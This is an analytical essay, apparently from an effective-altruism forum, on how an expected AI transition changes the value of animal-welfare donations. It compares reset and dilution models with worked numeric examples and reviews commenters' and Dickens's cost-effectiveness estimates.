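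The stance against factory farming lacks that symmetry. It could do good because a system that objects to factory farming may choose against it when it has the chance, and it could do harm because a clumsy version of the concern might keep farms going. These effects need not balance. If the chance of the good result is 1 in 1,000 and the chance of an equally large bad one is 0.9 in 1,000, the expected value is a gain of 100 million animal-years. Swapping the two chances gives a loss of the same size.

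Zero is therefore also an estimate, and an oddly exact one when a difference of 0.0001 either way matters so much. But this reply helps supporters of the wager less than they may hope, because zero needs an argument and so does any positive number. An analyst who enters 0.001 because it seems modest has assumed that the effect will be good, which is the point in dispute. Vaintrob and West's demand for a concrete reason makes more sense as a rule for deciding which projects to consider than as a measurement of what they are worth.

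Some people distrust tiny probabilities of huge gains even when they are sure of the direction of the effect. Tarsney offers a rough test of how much a choice depends on such probabilities. The test removes the best and worst outcomes of each option, up to some small probability, and finds how large that probability must be before a different option ranks first. For research on preventing extinction, he thinks it could be as little as a billionth of a billionth on pessimistic assumptions, or one in a hundred million or more on optimistic ones. He warns against taking these figures literally.

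The test treats reset and dilution differently. A one in a thousand chance of keeping everything is worth nothing once someone excludes the best thousandth of outcomes, but a certainty of keeping a thousandth holds its value however many of the best outcomes they exclude. Describing a long shot as a diluted effect can therefore lead people to accept a bet they would otherwise refuse. A 0.1 percent share of influence over a decision that only one side can win is a small chance of winning, and a donor who ignores small chances should ignore this one too. The test should therefore be applied to the results for animals, not to the shares of influence.

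### What each model implies about waiting

Donors who hold money back can respond to what they see, but what they need to watch for depends on the model. If an effect dilutes, people can measure the decline. When a food company buys fewer cage-free eggs each year, campaigners can respond by winning pledges from the companies that are taking its customers. Under a reset, the company buys the same number of eggs until the pledge is void, so its purchases give no warning. Campaigners have to watch for causes, such as a takeover, a bankruptcy or a new government, and keep enough money and staff to start again afterwards.

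Waiting is most valuable when a donor will learn which kinds of work survive. Suppose a campaign for a law and a campaign for company pledges would each be worth 100 after the transition if its effects lasted, but only one kind will last, and each is equally likely to. Money spent now on either has an expected later value of 50. A donor who waits until after the transition can fund the right one and get 100, if the money still buys as much. Vaintrob and West make a similar point when they favour flexible resources and expect advocates to know more as the world begins to change. If both effects were certain to shrink by half, the donor would have nothing to learn, and the only reason to wait would be that the money might grow.

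The transition could also erase or shrink the value of the reserve. Take the egg pledge with A at 1 million hen-years, B at 29 million and q or k at 0.1, so that a campaign now is worth 3.9 million. A donor who waits gives up A but could win all 29 million later if the money still worked as well as it does today. Waiting is better if the money keeps, on average, more than 3.9/29, or about 13 percent, of its power to help hens. The threshold is the same whether the 13 percent is the chance that the money still works or the fraction of its power that is sure to remain.

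That threshold may be harder to pass than it looks. Dickens argues that nobody will need human campaigners or policy experts once AI systems do their work better, and he thinks it implausible that shareholders will keep their property rights while everything else changes. The transition may therefore erase the value of any trained staff or shares that a movement has saved. If the transition also fixes who holds power, donors would be able to see what they had lost but unable to do anything about it.

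A commenter on *How should we adapt animal advocacy to near term AGI* has the same fear but draws the opposite conclusion. The commenter argues that if AI changes the world greatly within five to ten years, many of the methods that work today will stop working, so advocates should use the proven ones as fast as they can, although a shortage of funding makes that hard. This is good advice if the methods will lose their value sooner than the money will. A donor whose money depends on the same companies, laws and markets as the campaigns has little to gain by waiting.

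## How does the choice of model change which interventions rank highest?

In an invented example, a donor can fund one of three programmes that cost the same, and expects the AI transition at the start of year 10. A quick programme yields 100 units of good, all before the transition. A lasting reform yields 10 units a year for 40 years from year 3, which is 70 units before the transition and 330 after it if the transition doesn't reduce the reform's effect. An attempt to shape the values of AI systems yields nothing before the transition and 10,000 units after it, if its effect isn't diluted.

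If the transition erases everything, the quick programme scores 100, the reform 70 and the values work 0. If it takes nothing away, the scores are 100, 400 and 10,000, which reverses the order. Suppose instead that the same fraction k of every later effect remains. The scores are then

quick programme: 100

reform: 70 + 330k

values work: 10,000k

The reform overtakes the quick programme when 330k exceeds 30, which requires k above 9.1 percent. The values work overtakes the reform once k passes about 0.7 percent, and the quick programme once it passes 1 percent.

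| Fraction kept by every programme | Quick programme | Reform | Values work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 100 | 72 | 50 |
| 1% | 100 | 73 | 100 |
| 5% | 100 | 87 | 500 |
| 20% | 100 | 136 | 2,000 |

The erasure and shrinkage models give the same ranking if the donor uses the same average fraction kept in both, because expected value depends only on that average. But rounding "probably gone" down to zero favours the quick programme, and writing 2 percent for "heavily diluted" favours the values work.

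### A fraction for each programme

The reform never comes first in the table, and it would not at any other shared value of k. Well before k is high enough for the reform to beat the quick programme, the values work overtakes both. If the values work were worth only 1,000 units undiluted, the reform would come first, but only if k were between 9.1 and 10.4 percent. A donor who applies one discount to everything will therefore rarely choose a programme of middling speed and stakes, however sound it is.

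There is no reason for the fractions to be equal. The reform might be a law, which depends on courts and a government that still enforce it. The values work depends on later AI systems inheriting what people taught earlier ones. If each programme has its own fraction, any of the three can rank highest.

| Fraction kept by the reform | Fraction kept by the values work | Quick programme | Reform | Values work |
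|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5% | 100 | 136 | 50 |
| 5% | 0.5% | 100 | 87 | 50 |
| 5% | 3% | 100 | 87 | 300 |

The fractions for the values work differ by 2.5 percentage points, far less than anyone's uncertainty about them. The ranking depends on such small differences because the stakes are so unequal.

A yearly discount doesn't solve the problem. Vaintrob and West offered a ten percent yearly discount and a cut-off at year ten as rough alternatives. The reform scores about the same under both, 72 with the discount and 70 with the cut-off. The values work scores zero with the cut-off, but its score with the discount depends on when the 10,000 units arrive. If they all arrive in year 10, it scores about 3,500 and ranks first. If they arrive at 10 a year for a thousand years, starting in year 10, it scores about 35 and ranks last.

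Estimating separate fractions means asking what each effect depends on. A commenter on *How should we adapt animal advocacy to near term AGI* thinks the most robust work is whatever raises powerful people's and AI systems' moral concern for animals, because those who have that concern will make kinder choices in whatever world emerges. This is a good argument for a high k, but *On the desperate search for high-stakes action-guidance in TAIxAnimals*, a forum post about transformative AI and animals, gives reasons to doubt the size and even the direction of the benefit. People who come to care more about animals often eat more small animals, so the same amount of meat requires more animals. They also tend to support conserving habitats, which may be bad for the animals that live there.

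Another example in the post is an AI system that refuses to book tickets for bullfights. According to the post, this probably wouldn't reduce suffering much. A commenter replied that it would still be a victory, mainly because people who enjoy watching a bull's torture are unlikely to sympathise with other animals, and because campaigners against bullfighting could then move to other work. The reply shows how concern for animals might spread, but the commenter gives no reason to think it would extend from bulls to the far more numerous shrimps and chickens.

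Some programmes also have little left to gain after the transition. Vaintrob and West expect few farmed animals in a transformed world, and think any animals there will mostly exist because somebody values nature or tradition. They tentatively suggest that work aimed at that world should focus on wild animals. A farm reform might then lose its later value because few farms are left, even if the law remains in force. In the formula A + kB, cutting B from 330 to 33 lowers the total exactly as much as cutting k from 100 to 10 percent, so a donor who lowers both numbers because farms disappear counts the same loss twice.

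### A transition on an unknown date

The donor in the example knew when the transition would come. If it came in year 20 instead of year 10, the reform would yield 170 units before the transition and beat the quick programme even if the transition then erased everything. With a 30 percent chance of year 20 and a 70 percent chance of year 10, the reform would yield 100 units on average, the same as the quick programme.

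The chance that no transition comes matters even more, since the reform then yields its full 400 units. If any transition would erase the later effects, the reform matches the quick programme at a 9.1 percent chance of no transition. This equals the break-even value of k, because either way the donor expects to receive 9.1 percent of the 330 units. Groff thinks AI's impact is more likely than not to be either more than ten years away or not so radical. That probability includes a transition in year 11, by which time the reform would have yielded only 80 units. But if more than 9.1 percentage points of it are for AI that is not so radical, and no transition comes before year 10, the reform beats the quick programme even under a complete reset, so the choice of model doesn't change their order.

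Donors need to consider both how likely each transition date is and how much good they could do if the transition came then. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates these two quantities and calls the second "leverage", meaning the expected impact of a strategy given a particular timeline. A donor who thinks an early transition is most likely might still do better by preparing for a late one, if money would achieve much more in that case.

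The post on transformative AI and animals recommends something close to planning by leverage alone. It advises advocates to concentrate on plausible scenarios that give clear guidance about what to do and to ignore the rest, including futures in which humanity nearly dies out. Another author had proposed leaving the survivors of such futures instructions for producing food without animals. Dropping a scenario makes sense when nobody can say what would help in it, but it can also distort the ranking of interventions. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the transition takes nothing away and a 90 percent chance that it erases everything. The quick programme still scores 100 and the reform 103, so they are practically equal. An advocate who planned only for the scenario in which nothing is lost would score the reform at 400 and think it four times as good. The scenario in which everything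 is erased gives no guidance about the world after the transition, but it contains 90 percent of the reasons for preferring good done beforehand.

The same post suggests that advocates make only small changes, such as moving part of their donations from slow programmes to quick ones, and write down in advance what evidence would change their minds. It recommends watching mainly for signs of a slowdown, because evidence that the transition is less than a year away would leave little time to act. In the example, the donor could switch from the quick programme to the reform once the chance of a transition in year 20 passed 30 percent.

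### Shrimp stunners and saved lives

Vasco Grilo, commenting on the review by Vaintrob and West, calculated how such cut-offs affect real programmes. The Shrimp Welfare Project supplies electrical stunners that make shrimps unconscious before slaughter. Producers typically start using a stunner six to eight months after signing an agreement. Grilo allowed another year between the donation and the agreement, so the benefits start after about 1.6 years, and he assumed that they last ten years. Ignoring everything after year 5 leaves 3.4 years of benefit, or 34.2 percent of the total, while a cut-off at year 10 leaves 84.2 percent.

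An intervention that prevents a human death has effects for about 70 years, so the same cut-offs leave 7.14 and 14.3 percent of them. Grilo was interested in how the extra farmland needed to feed the people who survive affects the tiny animals in the soil, but the percentages hold for any benefit that a person enjoys evenly throughout life, including life itself.

Both cut-offs make shrimp stunning look better relative to saving lives, by a factor of 4.8 at five years and 5.9 at ten. Most of this increase comes from assuming that a saved life is worth nothing after the transition. The next table keeps the ten-year cut-off for stunning and varies only how much of a saved life's remaining 60 years the donor counts.

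| Later years of a saved life that count | Value left, shrimp stunning | Value left, saving a life | Shift in favour of stunning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 14.3% | 5.9 times |
| Half | 84.2% | 57.1% | 1.5 times |
| All | 84.2% | 100% | 0.84 times |

If humanity survives the transition, the last row is much closer to the truth than the first, and accounting for AI then slightly favours the charity that saves lives. A donor who switched from health charities to shrimp charities because of a uniform ten-year cut-off would have relied on the assumption least likely to hold.

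The opposite extreme is near-certainty that AI will kill everyone. For people who put that chance at 99 percent or more, *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* suggests funding technical research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), funding attempts at a worldwide moratorium, or accepting death and giving to charities that improve welfare soon. Extinction would reduce the benefits of some of these charities much more than others. If everyone dies in year 10, a child saved today loses 60 of the expected 70 years, whereas someone relieved of pain this year has had nearly all of the benefit.

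Grilo's cut-offs also change the ranking within a single field. Of the invertebrate organisations he recommended, only the Shrimp Welfare Project would keep his recommendation under a cut-off of five or ten years, because the others' research would probably take much longer to help any animal. He doesn't adopt either cut-off, since he favours a forecast that remote work will be fully automated in about twenty years.

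### How much better must a slow programme be?

If a programme produces value only after the transition, it must be worth 1/k times as much as a quick one, before discounting, to match it, where k is the chance of survival. At a k of 10 percent, that is ten times as much. Five times as much is enough only if k is 20 percent, or if k is 10 percent and the programme produces about a ninth of its value before the transition. The reform in the example produces 17.5 percent of its value early, so at a k of 10 percent it needs to be worth only 3.9 times as much as the quick programme. It is worth four times as much, so it ranks slightly higher.

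A moderate guess is that AI makes quick programmes three or four times as attractive relative to slower ones. For the reform, a threefold shift implies a k of about 19 percent, and a fourfold shift implies about 9 percent. A complete reset would produce a 5.7-fold shift, because the figure for the reform would fall from 400 to 70. The steeper curve for the Polish campaign implied a shift of about fourfold. None of these shifts would change the ranking for a donor who already preferred the quick programme, or for one who started out thinking the reform was ten times as good.

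Many slow programmes had poor odds before anyone considered AI. Suppose a research programme can help wild animals in 15 years only if funding, political stability, democratic institutions, public concern for nature and people's control over natural environments all last that long. If each has an independent 3 percent chance of failing in any year, the chance that all five last is about 10 percent. To rank above a quick programme, the slow one would have to be worth more than ten times as much if it succeeded. An AI transition that halved its chance of success would raise that multiple to twenty. A programme worth only five times as much would rank below the quick one in either case, so AI would not change the decision.

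The best grant for an individual donor also depends on what others have already funded. If the first grant to a quick programme yields 100 units and the next only 50, the second grant should go to the reform, which yields 70 even if the transition erases everything afterwards. A movement that fully accepted the reset model could therefore still have good reason to fund some slow work.

### Undercut or outweighed

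Hayley Clatterbuck, a philosopher who has worked on choosing between causes, says that AI undercuts a project if the transition destroys the project's value, and outweighs it if the value remains but work on AI does more good. She doubts that AI always outweighs other projects and never undercuts them. In the example, the reform is undercut when k is 5 percent, because it then ranks below the quick programme. When k is 20 percent, the reform ranks above the quick programme, but the values work outweighs it provided the values work keeps more than 1.4 percent of its own effect.

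A commenter on *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless* warns that people tend to ask whether AI makes their current work useless, when they should ask whether something else would do much more good. Someone who runs the reform and estimates k at 20 percent can truthfully say the work is still worthwhile, but may never compare it with the values work.

In *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general*, Michael Dickens (2026) tries to compare two ways to spend a dollar on AI work. One is general alignment, the problem of getting a superintelligent system to pursue any goal at all without killing everyone. The other is making sure an aligned system treats animals well.

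He put the cost of solving general alignment at between $1 billion and $1 trillion, and guessed that solving the animal problem would be 3 to 30 times cheaper. He also guessed that each dollar spent on the neglected animal problem, which has received almost nothing so far, attracts enough further work to multiply its effect by 1 to 10. These ranges have long upper tails, so their averages are about 12 and 4. But solving the animal problem helps only if somebody solves general alignment, which his inputs make 12 percent likely, and only if an aligned system would not have been good for animals anyway, which he thinks 30 percent likely. Multiplying the four numbers gives

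12 × 4 × 0.12 × 0.3 = 1.7

A dollar therefore buys 1.7 times as much progress on the animal problem, after adjusting for the chance that the progress is useless. The 90 percent range is 0.22 to 5.1.

Progress on the two problems may not be equally valuable, so Dickens also compared the benefits to animals alone. General alignment helps animals by making a good default outcome possible. If a good outcome is worth 1 and a bad one does between 0.01 and 0.1 units of harm, solving alignment is worth about 0.69 to animals on average. Solving the animal problem as well turns a slightly harmful outcome into a good one, a gain of about 1.04. This raises the advantage of the animal work to about 2.7.

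Changing one guess reverses this result. If a dollar on the animal problem attracts no further work, the multiplier of 4 becomes 1, and general alignment is 1.5 times as good for animals as work on the animal problem. Dickens calls the choice a close call.

Dickens's least certain input is how bad a bad outcome would be. He concedes that a future full of suffering wild animals could justify a figure many times larger than his. If the bad outcome were as bad as the good one is good, general alignment would be worth 0.4 to animals and the animal work 2, which gives the animal work an advantage of nearly nine to one. If the bad outcome were more than about 2.3 times as bad as the good one is good, then by the same arithmetic, solving general alignment would harm animals on average, because Dickens treats a misaligned system as neither good nor bad for them.

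Two of Dickens's inputs are also linked. He expects today's main approaches to alignment to fail, and thinks they would be unlikely to produce a system that is good for animals by default. Someone more hopeful about those approaches should raise the chance of solving alignment and lower the chance that animals do well by default. Setting them to 30 and 50 percent, respectively, changes the 1.7 to 7.2.

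In a sense Dickens's model combines dilution with a reset. Each problem is either solved or unsolved, but every dollar gets a proportional share of the credit for solving it. He notes that donors care about the chance that their dollar tips the problem from unsolved to solved, and says he dropped that version because it made the math awkward. The two versions can give very different results. Suppose solving the animal problem will cost between $100 million and $200 million, with every amount equally likely.

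| Money the field will spend in total | Chance that an extra $1 million solves the problem | Proportional credit for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 0 | 0.7% |
| $150 million | 1% | 0.7% |
| $250 million | 0 | 0.7% |

At $50 million the field is certain to fall short, and at $250 million it would have succeeded anyway. Proportional credit overstates a dollar's effect in both cases and slightly understates it in between. For a field that starts with almost no money, the natural worry is falling short. Attracting further funding then does more than multiply a dollar's effect, because the dollar may have no effect without it.

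Dickens used the result to support his first choice, campaigning to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI until people know how to make it safe. He had already ranked such campaigns above alignment research, and the model's results suggested that work for animals is not dramatically better than alignment research. He therefore inferred that the campaigns beat the animal work too. This holds only if the campaigns beat alignment research by more than the animal work does. If the campaigns were 1.5 times as good as alignment research and the animal work 1.7 times as good, the animal work would still be ahead.

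The model also leaves out some ways work on AI values could fail. The 12 and 30 percent chances already reduce the values work in the example to 3.6 percent of its 10,000 units. Vaintrob and West add that developers may train future systems by entirely different methods, and that competition may shape the treatment of animals more than anyone's values do. For example, farmers who care about their animals struggle to run cruelty-free farms because cheaper farms undersell them. If each of these two worries has an even chance of being right, 0.9 percent remains, just below the break-even point of 1 percent.

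### Saving to give later

A donor can also save the money instead of funding any of the three programmes now. If it grows by 7 percent a year, money that buys 100 units of good today would buy 197 in year 10, provided the price of doing good had not changed. Under a reset, in which the saved money either keeps its buying power or becomes worthless, saving beats the quick programme if the money has more than a 51 percent chance of keeping its buying power. It beats the reform with a k of 20 percent if that chance is above 69 percent.

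The dilution case depends on what the money buys. Suppose the world economy grows tenfold during those ten years while the donor's savings double. If the donor pays for something with a stable cost, such as converting a barn, the savings buy 197 units. If the donor must outbid others, such as for politicians' attention, the savings' share of the economy has fallen to a fifth of what it was, and they buy only about 20 units. Saving therefore suits causes that need equipment or labour better than causes that need political influence.

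Michael St Jules points out that animal advocates may grow rich from their AI investments, which weakens the case for an individual donor to save. If many advocates grow rich, cheap opportunities may be gone before a later donor arrives, and some improvements will happen without any donor. But shares in AI companies would probably be worth most in the futures where a transition happens, which is when a donor with a reserve would want to spend it. Vaintrob and West recommend raising money from people who already hold such investments.

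A donor who waits also loses the chance to fund work that can only be done early. Harris mentions the argument that advocates should build capacity now because greater wealth and better meat substitutes will make their work more cost-effective later. Harris is unsure about it because the present may be an unusually influential time for deciding what follows the transition. In the example, the values work is available only before year 10. A donor certain of having 197 units to spend later should still fund it now if it keeps more than 2 percent of its effect.

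Donors can use small grants to keep a choice open without saving much money. Suppose a research field would close without support, and a donor can keep it going by giving up 5 units of other good. If the field's methods have a 10 percent chance of still working after the transition, and would then yield 200 units, the grant has an expected value of 20 units. If the donor's estimate of the field's work already includes those 200 units, adding them again as the value of keeping the choice open would count them twice.

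### Organisations that can adapt

Harris recommends that animal charities build up reserves so that they can act decisively at important moments and worry less about their funders' opinions. Harris also thinks they need to learn about transformative AI. Most existing training teaches advocates to use AI tools to do their current work more efficiently, but Harris expects that their plans will have to change. Vaintrob and West think that flexible capacity and research on strategy may remain useful both before and after the transition.

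The two models can rank programmes differently even when q and k are equal. Suppose one organisation specialises in the reform, which yields 70 units before the transition and up to 330 after it. Another runs the same reform but spends a fifth of its budget on learning other methods, so its reform work yields 56 before and up to 264 after.

If newcomers dilute everyone's influence and each organisation is certain to keep a tenth of its later effect, the specialist scores 103 and the adaptable organisation 82. New methods help little because the newcomers have as much influence over the new decisions as over the old ones.

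Now suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the transition makes the old methods useless and a 10 percent chance that it leaves them untouched. The specialist still scores 103. The adaptable organisation scores 82 plus whatever it achieves by starting again in the futures where the old methods fail. If it regains half of its later effect in those futures, it scores 201.

The result depends on what the transition destroys. If it wipes out the charity's money and staff along with its methods, nobody is left to start again, so the specialist ranks higher. Flexibility also helps under some kinds of dilution, such as when a food company's customers move to its competitors and campaigners can follow them.

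Finding methods that work in a transformed world could take years, and advocates would probably make many mistakes on the way. But the adaptable organisation needs to regain only about 9 percent of its later effect to match the specialist. That equals less than three years at full effect out of 33, so it could spend 30 years looking for a method that works and still do as well, if its staff and money lasted.
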